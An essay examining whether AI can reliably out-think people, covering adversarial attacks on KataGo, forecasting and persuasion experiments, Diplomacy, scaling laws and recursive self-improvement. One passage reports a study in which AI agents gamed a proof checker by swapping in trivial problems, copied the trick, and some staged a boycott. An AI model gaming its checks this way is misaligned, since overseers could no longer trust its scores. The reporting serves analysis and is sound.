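A program with good average results can still have a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though they lose to amateurs.

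In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the main attack, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a closed loop. The attacker then gradually surrounds the loop from outside, and KataGo treats the loop as safe until it is too late to save it. Letting KataGo search much further before each move made the attack succeed less often, but the attacker still won 72% of the time when KataGo examined ten million positions a move.

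The same attack worked against other superhuman programs without retraining, and people can learn it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The new attackers won 91% of games against the updated KataGo, 81% against a version that had gone through several rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against a program built on a different type of neural network. The defences helped against the attacks they were designed for, but not against new ones.

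Elo gives each player a single rating, so it can't represent a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. A 97% score against KataGo would put the attacker about 600 points above it, but the attacker's losses to amateurs put it far below.

It is also doubtful that the attacker out-thinks KataGo, because out-thinking requires both sides to have equal information, or the difference to be accounted for. The attacker had trained on a huge number of games against an opponent that couldn't change, while KataGo had no record of the attacker and learned nothing between games. People may have similar weaknesses, but nobody can check by playing millions of games against an unchanging copy of a grandmaster, and a real grandmaster who lost twice to the same trick would study it.

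### What "reliably" can mean

The definition of transcendental intelligence requires a machine to out-think capable opponents reliably. "Reliably" could mean winning most games against strong opponents who play as they normally do, which KataGo has done for years. It could also mean continuing to win when opponents have time to look for the machine's weaknesses, which KataGo fails to do. It can't mean winning every game, because an opponent who plays perfectly can avoid losing at checkers and probably at chess.

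The stricter reading fits the idea of a top tier better, because a capable opponent who keeps losing will look for a weakness. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, an online player describes beating Leela with a very old opening line. A fair version of the test would let both sides learn between games. Libratus came close to passing such a test, staying ahead for 20 days while four professionals searched for its flaws and it repaired them. But it did so in only one form of poker, with fixed rules and an exact score.

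## Out-thinking people outside games

The rules of poker limit what an opponent can do. In a war, an election or a business deal, nobody has a complete list of moves, much of the information is missing or false, and the losing side can walk away, hire a lawyer or find an ally. Machines that are unbeatable at chess may have no great advantage in these situations.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess is a misleading guide to other work because machines win at it through speed, and most work doesn't depend on long calculations or fast reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. They expect AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess, in only a few real-world tasks. In many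 others, they think, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans ...". They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They give no figure for "meaningfully", and they admit it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as impatience.

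Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. The comparison is fair as long as the person contributes something. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a human partner can hardly do better than accept the machine's moves, so a person with an AI is no stronger than the AI alone.

### Irreducible error

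Forecasting researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast therefore scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25.

Suppose that an event has a chance q of happening, given everything that anyone could know beforehand, and a forecaster says p. The expected score is

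q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the irreducible error, which remains even when the forecast is exactly right. The second is the forecaster's own mistake. If q is 0.7, the irreducible error is 0.21, and someone who says 60% or 80% has an expected score of 0.22. No rival, however intelligent, can have an expected score better than 0.21, so nobody can beat that person by more than 0.01 on average on such questions. Any two forecasters close to the irreducible error must therefore have similar expected scores.

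A small difference in score can still be profitable. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the true chance is 52%. The market's expected Brier score is only 0.0004 worse than that of a forecaster who knows the true chance, but buying the contract earns an average profit of 4%.

The limit also depends on the available information. Imagine a group of events that all look 70% likely to anyone who reads the newspapers. A machine that also reads local court records might find that half of them are 90% likely and the other half 50%. The irreducible error would then average 0.17 instead of 0.21.

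Nobody can measure q for a single election, so it is hard to tell how close people are to the limit. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a standard analysis that splits the Brier score into three parts. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Reliability measures calibration, meaning whether events that a forecaster calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. None of the three parts shows how much more resolution was possible.

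Forecasters may already be near the limit in football. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven language models on 104 matches, using a version of the score that covers home win, draw and away win. The best model scored 0.497 on forecasts made two hours before kick-off, and the bookmakers' odds scored 0.498. But the models could look things up before answering, so they may have agreed with the bookmakers partly because they had read similar information.

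Sport is a poor guide to how predictable politics is. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch predictable games. In one study of sport, prediction markets beat always guessing 50% by 0.04 Brier points. Professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, beat it by 0.13. The essay gives a 70% chance that machines will far surpass the best people, but it relies on rough analogies, such as assuming that AI will improve on today's forecasters by as much as they improved on earlier ones.

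### Forecasting contests

Until recently, people were clearly better than machines at forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports four quarterly contests, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, between a team of Metaculus professionals and a team of the best bots. The professionals won every contest, and by a wider margin in the last than in the first. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that professionals won again in spring 2026, when ten of them answered 99 questions that the top bots had also answered.

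On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Over about four months, the questions covered events as varied as the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, so the result doesn't settle the first prediction.

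The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025 the superforecasters led the best model by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would match them in November 2026. By July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several probably had. The top system came from Cassi AI.

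Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and on those Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives their scores for 11 August as 76.6 and 75.6, on an index where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. Both could see an earlier market price for each question, and repeating that price would have earned 70.9. Cassi's system therefore improved on the price by 5.7 points and the superforecasters by 4.7. Of 527 forecasters with enough finished questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus had allowed for the number of comparisons.

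The human score is also old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that it comes from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is relevant to the first prediction, which refers specifically to teams. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

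The machines' advantage seems to come mostly from reading more and reading faster. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He thinks the models' judgement is generally worse than people's, but that judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often rely on it when they have no time for analysis. The cup's winner, Jeffrey Liang, built his bot in under 150 hours and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them, so elaborate engineering can't be the main explanation. To find out who reasons better, researchers could give people and machines the same evidence and enough time to read it.

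Machines also do less well on some kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the experts consulted for it thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. These ask how one event would change the chances of another, such as whether an election result would make a stock market crash more likely. Forecasts over many years remain almost untested. People and machines also share some blind spots. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year.

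As worded, the first prediction still stands, because a tie with a human score that was two years old and a win in an open contest don't amount to meaningfully outperforming trained teams. But the tie is weak support for the theory behind the prediction, since machines would tie with people if both had reached the limit, and also if machines were on their way to surpassing them.

The same small gaps can also be measured in money. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in the site's history, so luck and selection probably explain part of it, but a gain that large would be surprising if the market's prices could not be improved on.

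### Persuasion

Human experts do much worse against AI in the evidence on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

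The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They chose the proposals, were each paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Number | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
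| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | 6 models | About 13 points |

The coached debaters practised against the AI and looked at what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved slightly, though this could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. No individual's estimated effect was as large as the AI's average.

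The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones.

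The AI overwhelmed the debaters with a larger number of arguments, which doesn't count as out-thinking them because the definition used here requires equal speed. Even when slowed down, though, it tied with some of the best debaters in the world after they had spent about 16 paid hours preparing. It could recall facts that they had to look up, so the tie doesn't show that it reasoned as well as they did.

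In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This experiment had no slowed-down AI, so the AI's advantage may again have come from writing more.

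None of this meets the terms of the second prediction. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and many willingly give a few pence to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, doesn't show whether AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous, because the cost was so small. An experiment in which researchers tried to persuade people to give up their savings would be more relevant, but an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve it.

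The results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If champion debaters were already near the limit of persuasion, an AI couldn't have shifted opinions 50% more than they did. A defender of the prediction could reply that the limit is lower when people have something to lose, because they are more careful, but that claim needs its own evidence.

The advantage also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Outside an experiment, people can stop reading or ask a friend, and someone who trusts their doctor may be less easily persuaded by a stranger with more facts.

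### Bargaining in Diplomacy

Negotiation is a large part of the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for a majority of 34 supply centres. They need allies, but allies can break their promises. Programs that only submitted moves became competitive with people in 2019, and later ones reached superhuman strength, according to *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024).

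In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played the full game of Diplomacy in an online league, combining a language model that wrote messages with a separate system that planned moves. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) notes that the original work did not settle whether Cicero won through language or strategy. In the paper's experiments, people played against Cicero and marked the messages they thought deceptive. Cicero kept winning but was worse than people at deception and persuasion, which suggests that it won mainly by choosing better moves.

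Cicero's success is better evidence of out-thinking than the persuasion experiments, because good planning is reasoning and Cicero didn't win by flooding people with text. Speed may still have helped, since the league allowed five minutes for each round of negotiation, in which a person might have to talk to six rivals and work out a move. Chess players did much better in odds games against Leela when they had more time, and the same might be true of Diplomacy players. Cicero also played anonymously, so its opponents had no reason to look for weaknesses specific to a machine.

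Later research has focused on how Cicero and its successors negotiate. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* turned Cicero into an adviser whose suggestions helped novices compete with experienced players. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a person with an AI is a different opponent from a person alone. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared the tactics of people and language models and related them to success in the game. Neither study shows a newer machine out-bargaining expert human negotiators who know they are facing a machine and have time to prepare.

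### Moves that nobody listed

People who expect machines to far surpass humans can reply that all these contests were too narrow. The researchers chose the goal and the means, such as stating a probability or sending a text message. In an open conflict, a more intelligent opponent might win by a move nobody had thought of. We couldn't expect to predict that move, just as a beginner can't predict how a grandmaster will win.

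A program called Eurisko did something like this on a small scale in 1981. Its author, Douglas Lenat, used it to enter a tournament for a war game in which players designed fleets of spaceships within a budget. Eurisko designed a strange fleet of mostly small, slow, heavily armed ships, and it won. The organisers changed the rules for the next year, and Eurisko won again. They then told Lenat they would end the tournament if he won a third time, so he withdrew.

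The story supports both sides. The program found designs that experienced players had overlooked, although Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit. But the organisers ended its winning streak by acting outside the game's rules, which required no skill at designing fleets.

The reply is right that failing to imagine a winning move doesn't show that none exists. But the failure isn't evidence that one exists either, and if every failed search is taken as proof that the move is well hidden, no result could count against the reply. To test the reply, defenders could list before a contest every way they think they might lose, and estimate the chance of losing in some other way. If they estimated 5% and a machine beat them in an unlisted way in half the trials, the reply would have real support.

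Such a test would need a skilled human team attacking the same defenders with the same tools, information and time. If the human team surprised the defenders just as often, this would show that defenders are bad at listing possible attacks, not that machines out-think people. The defenders would also need to be free to change the contest halfway through, as they would be in real life, and the researchers would have to publish the machine's failures along with its successes.

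Irreducible error also limits unlisted moves that depend on predicting people. A plan that needs ten independent guesses about how people will react, each 90% likely to be right, works only about 35% of the time. A machine could improve those odds by revising the plan along the way, or it could choose a plan that needs hardly any guesses, like a burglar who uses a copy of the key instead of persuading the owner to open the door.

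## Ceilings that could stop machines in practice

Machines have caught up with people in some contests of prediction and persuasion, and no known law of nature limits them to roughly the human level. But a machine with transcendental intelligence might be possible in principle and still never be built, because the money or the ideas ran out first.

### Six ceilings

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which the growth of machine intelligence might stop.

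| What sets the ceiling | Example | Could a new method lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner can lose a game that starts heavily in its opponent's favour | No |
| Resources | The solar system has only one star to supply energy | No, but expanding to other stars would raise it slowly |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows | Yes, with another kind of computer |
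| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power | Yes, with another kind of program |
| Training data | Nobody has written down everything an experienced nurse notices about a patient | Yes, if machines can learn from sensors or practice |
| The starting system | A model that can rewrite its instructions but not itself soon runs out of improvements | Yes, by starting from a different system |

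Expanding to other stars is slow because travelling between them is slow. A civilisation that spreads at a fixed speed reaches eight times as much space in twice the time, which is far less than exponential growth would need.

Rapid self-improvement could stop far below the limits of intelligence itself, though Ord warns that discussions of it sometimes assume otherwise and so picture a perfectly rational machine. If the starting system set the ceiling, the result might be only a little better than today's best models, but human researchers could then try another design. Any of the last four ceilings in the table would be permanent only if neither people nor machines could ever find a way past it. That is possible, but it is hard to see what evidence could establish it in advance.

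### What more computing power buys

The most direct way to improve machines is to keep doing what has worked. The argument for this has three steps.

1. Models that developers train with more computing power make smaller errors, and the improvement follows a regular curve.
2. The computing power available for AI is growing very fast.
3. So models will keep getting better for as long as that growth lasts.

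The curve in step 1 is a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by the same percentage. For language models, the error measures how badly they predict the next piece of text. If each tenfold increase cuts the error by 11%, halving it takes six such increases, or a million times the computing power. Halving it again takes another millionfold increase.

For step 2, Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, developers spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms get the same performance from a third of the computation, which is like having three times the hardware. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They call the combined quantity effective compute, and ten years of tenfold growth would multiply it by ten billion.

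The contribution of algorithms is hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates ranging from about 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models to 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model. Effective compute grows about 9-fold or about 38-fold a year, depending on which estimate is right.

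Step 3 leaves open how much ability this growth in effective compute adds. If ability grew in proportion to effective compute, it too would grow about tenfold a year. But if each equal gain in ability needed ten times as much effective compute as the one before, ability would rise by only one such gain a year, and its growth would slow as soon as any of the three trends slowed.

| What keeps growing | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for each equal gain |
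|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | About 10 times | 1 year |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | 1.5 years |
| Hardware only | 1.5 times | 5.7 years |

Spending can't keep growing at its current rate for long. To stay on trend, a company that spent $1 billion on hardware this year would have to spend about $9.5 trillion in ten years, close to a third of what the US economy now produces in a year. If algorithms also stopped improving, ten steps that would have taken ten years would take 57. Progress would continue, but people living through it might not easily distinguish the slowdown from a hard ceiling.

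### Data, testing and waiting

More computing power also helps less when something else is scarce. Genewein and colleagues describe several such frictions and ways around them, and consider the size of each an open question.

One possible ceiling is data. Developers may run out of new high-quality text this decade, and a model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can get worse. But a model can spend a long time on a problem, keep its best answers and train on those, much as AlphaZero improved by learning from its own games. Where there is a good simulator, more computing power produces more data. This works well for programming, because a computer can run the code and check the result, but less well for diplomacy, because nobody can simulate a foreign government accurately.

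Testing may be a harder problem. To improve a machine automatically, developers need a score, and a capable machine may find a way to raise the score without getting better at the task. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. When the agents began to struggle, one found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating.

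Testing machines becomes harder once they outperform people, who can then no longer judge an answer by comparing it with their own. Developers could have AI systems write the tests, or make the systems compete with one another so that the standard rises as they improve. They could also set open-ended goals, such as scientific progress, but results would come slowly. Nobody yet has a practical test of general ability above the human level. The problem is particularly serious for conceptual leaps, because it may take years to show that a new concept is useful.

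Experiments take time too. A faster computer can't speed up a chemical reaction or the construction of a chip factory. Even software research involves a lot of waiting. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. More capable researchers could choose their experiments better and so need fewer. They could also run many at once or replace some with simulations.

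Finally, governments or companies might deliberately stop or slow AI development, perhaps after a serious accident. Genewein and colleagues think that economic and military rivalry could override such a decision. A lasting ban could keep machines from ever reaching the top tier, but it would not show whether they were capable of reaching it.

### When AI improves AI

Some of these frictions would weaken if AI did more of the research. Better AI could then produce better AI, in the loop known as recursive self-improvement. Ord starts from an equation that many researchers use to model it:

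dA/dt = kA^r

A is the ability of the AI systems, and dA/dt is how fast that ability is growing. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r determines how much a gain in ability speeds up further growth. Doubling A doubles the speed of growth if r is 1, quadruples it if r is 2, and multiplies it by only about 1.4 if r is 0.5.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 a year.

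| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

When r is between 0 and 1, ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is 1, the doubling time stays the same, which is exponential growth. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is 2, the doublings take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, which add up to 12 months, so ability becomes infinite at the end of the year, a mathematical singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, but the equation might still be accurate for part of the growth.

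He also thinks the equation makes a singularity look too easy, because it treats improvement as continuous. In reality, each system has to be built before it can help build the next. Suppose each round takes three months and raises ability from A to A + A². Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and after 15 months it is over three million. This is extraordinarily fast, but ability is still finite after any number of rounds.

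To reach infinity, the systems would have to fit infinitely many rounds of improvement into a limited time, so the time per round must shrink towards zero. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, described such a case in 1985. AIs that do research double the speed of computers, including the ones they run on, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. The time must also shrink quickly enough. If the rounds took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total would grow without limit and there would be no singularity.

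Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could cut the time per round of improvement to nearly zero. A system might redesign its own instructions and tools in seconds, but a better way of training models takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system and would soon run out of things to improve.

Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth might settle into a steady exponential. It could then flatten as a previously negligible effect, such as a shortage of data, became important. Human population growth shows how misleading the early part of such a curve can be. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a well-known 1960 model which implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if its growth kept accelerating. The population is about eight billion,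 and in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Objections to runaway growth

The philosopher Thorstad doubts that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs very strong evidence. David Chalmers, who defends it, argued that small differences in the ability to design machines lead to large differences in the results. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person invented nothing comparable. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

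Good ideas usually get harder to find. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and progress continued only because companies spent far more on research.

A single bottleneck can also limit the speed of a whole project. Suppose a research project takes nine months of thinking and programming and one month of waiting for an experiment. If a machine does the nine months of work a thousand times faster, it finishes that part in under seven hours, but the project still takes just over a month, which is less than ten times faster overall. Thorstad adds that resources and the laws of physics eventually slow any such process.

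His last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reserves.

A good reply to the objection about ideas is that the supply of researchers might grow faster than the difficulty of the research. It takes years to train a human researcher, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could run about 20 times as many artificial ones within hours or weeks. Ord describes a standard economic model of these two effects, in which A is the efficiency of the AI systems, so doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research. The model gives r = 1 + λ − β, where λ is higher the more extra researchers add to progress, and β is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.2 and growth accelerates,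 even though ideas are getting harder to find. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling of A takes longer than the last.

*Rebooting the Singularity*, co-written by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, replies to recent sceptics with philosophical arguments and a mathematical model of when rapid growth could happen. It concludes only that the possibility still deserves serious attention. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position, arguing that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that large changes in a short time are credible.

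The evidence about linear gains is weaker than it looks. Linear progress in Elo ratings is exponential on another scale, and chaos limits weather forecasts no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. Thorstad can still fairly ask his opponents which measure of intelligence they expect to explode.

Much of Thorstad's case concerns speed, but slow growth is not a ceiling. If r is 0.5, ability eventually passes every level. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. He offers this as an example of growth too slow for an explosion, but a thousandfold gain in 20 years would hardly support the claim that machines never reach the top tier. The bottlenecks and physical constraints he describes could set a real ceiling, though he gives no reason to expect it near the human level.

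### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the current strength of the loop in which better algorithms lead to more capable models, which in turn lead to better algorithms. They ask whether this loop could keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power. For each link, they estimate the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in input, then multiply the estimates. The product, adjusted for how new ideas help or hinder later ones, must be above 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

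The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. By one estimate, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for AI progress to sustain itself. Since AI tools that write code came into use, the real figure has been about 9%, so the feedback loop has roughly 0.6 of the strength it needs. In a simple loop of that strength, a gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and so on, for a total of 2.5 including the original gain. AI therefore amplifies each outside improvement, but progress fades without new ones.

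Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They think this effect has been getting stronger, so the loop might begin to sustain itself in the near future. Ord would not treat even a self-sustaining loop as proof of a coming explosion, because the long-run outcome depends on the whole course of growth, which measurements over a limited period cannot show.

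An acceleration could also be short-lived. Suppose that training a model has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no computing power at all, the total needed would only halve. Other improvements also have low ceilings. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most become twice as efficient.

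The acceleration might also be narrow. AI might improve rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising algorithms or proving theorems, and much more slowly at others. A machine could then produce remarkable mathematics but still be an ordinary negotiator. Transcendental intelligence requires out-thinking opponents across many domains, so a narrow acceleration would not be enough.

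### Many copies of a human-level mind

A ceiling on each machine may matter less if there are enough machines. Genewein and colleagues consider a case in which individual systems stop improving near the human level while effective compute keeps growing. Companies could then run millions or even billions of copies, each working much faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this would not be the step from AGI to ASI.

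The number of copies is large enough to match the yardstick for ASI, which is tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. If 20,000 copies were each as good as one of those experts and ten times as fast, they could do in one year what 20,000 experts do in ten. A million such copies would need about a week. The copies might also become cheap to run. If the cost of a given computation falls by three quarters each year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

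However, this assumes each copy is an expert, while Genewein and colleagues define AGI by the median human. A million people of average mathematical ability might never find a proof that one specialist could. Copying helps here, because a company could train one system as a specialist and run as many copies as it needed.

It also assumes that the copies can divide up the work. They can't if each step depends on the result of the last, or if they are all waiting for the same experiment. Copies may also make the same mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. With 101 copies that each have the same 60% chance but always give the same answer, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of nearly identical systems can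 gain from working together. Such a group would have some advantages, since its members could share what they learned almost immediately, and one coordinator could talk to all of them directly.

A large enough collective might make conceptual leaps that no single copy is likely to make. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of forming an important new concept in a year. If their chances are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of a million copies succeeds that year. But if the abstraction barrier is real and each copy's chance is zero, extra copies won't help. The collective would also have to recognise the one good idea among a million proposals, which raises the problem of testing again.

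The collective would probably beat human organisations at a great many things, but it might do so only by doing more work, not by out-thinking them. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same total working time. If 20,000 experts had ten years, 20,000 copies running at ten times human speed would get one year. If the copies only tied, their usual advantage would come from speed. If they won, they would have reasoned or cooperated better, which would count as out-thinking. The experts would also need time to look for weaknesses. A trick that fooled one copy might fool all of them until one noticed and passed the solution to the rest. The attack on KataGo, for example, worked in game after game.

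## What evidence could reveal a ceiling

If machines stop improving, that alone won't show that they have reached the barrier in premise 3. Developers may have run out of money, relied on a test that is too easy to measure further gains, or taken a method as far as it can go. Apparent progress doesn't rule out a ceiling either, because progress can seem strong even when a ceiling is close.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see from below

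The simplest equation for growth towards a ceiling is the logistic equation, which Ord uses as an example:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

A is ability, k is the early growth rate and K is the ceiling. While A is much smaller than K, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards 0 and growth slows to almost nothing.

Suppose that ability starts at 1% of the ceiling and at first doubles every four months.

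| Ability as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate as a share of its early value | Months to get there | Months with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| 25% | 75% | 20.2 | 18.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 26.5 | 22.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 39.2 | 26.0 |

At a tenth of the ceiling, ability is still growing at 90% of its early rate and is only about two weeks behind where that rate would have put it. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its Capabilities Index since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The estimates are 17% apart, partly because they cover different periods and use different methods. Even halfway to the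 ceiling, the delay is only four months, and a late product launch could cause the same delay.

Genewein and colleagues expect growth to eventually follow an S-shaped curve, but think no one knows when the slowdown will begin. Early on, it is hard to measure whether AI speeds up research faster than the problems get harder, and either rate may change later.

A clear slowdown wouldn't settle the question either, since slow growth is not a ceiling.

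### Tests that run out

Benchmark saturation happens when scores reach the top of a test. Scores on a test marked out of 100 must flatten as they approach 100, whether or not the systems are still improving.

In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. Progress in mathematics continued, with Alpöge and Claude proving the Riemann hypothesis less than three months later.

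The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors can create a false ceiling. If one in ten answers in the answer key is wrong, a perfect mathematician will score 90%, and models will seem to stop improving at that score.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, also reached the limit of what its tasks could measure. The longest tasks took a skilled person about 16 hours, so in spring 2026 METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. If METR had kept the same tasks and plotted 16 hours for every later model, its graph would have shown a plateau caused entirely by the task list.

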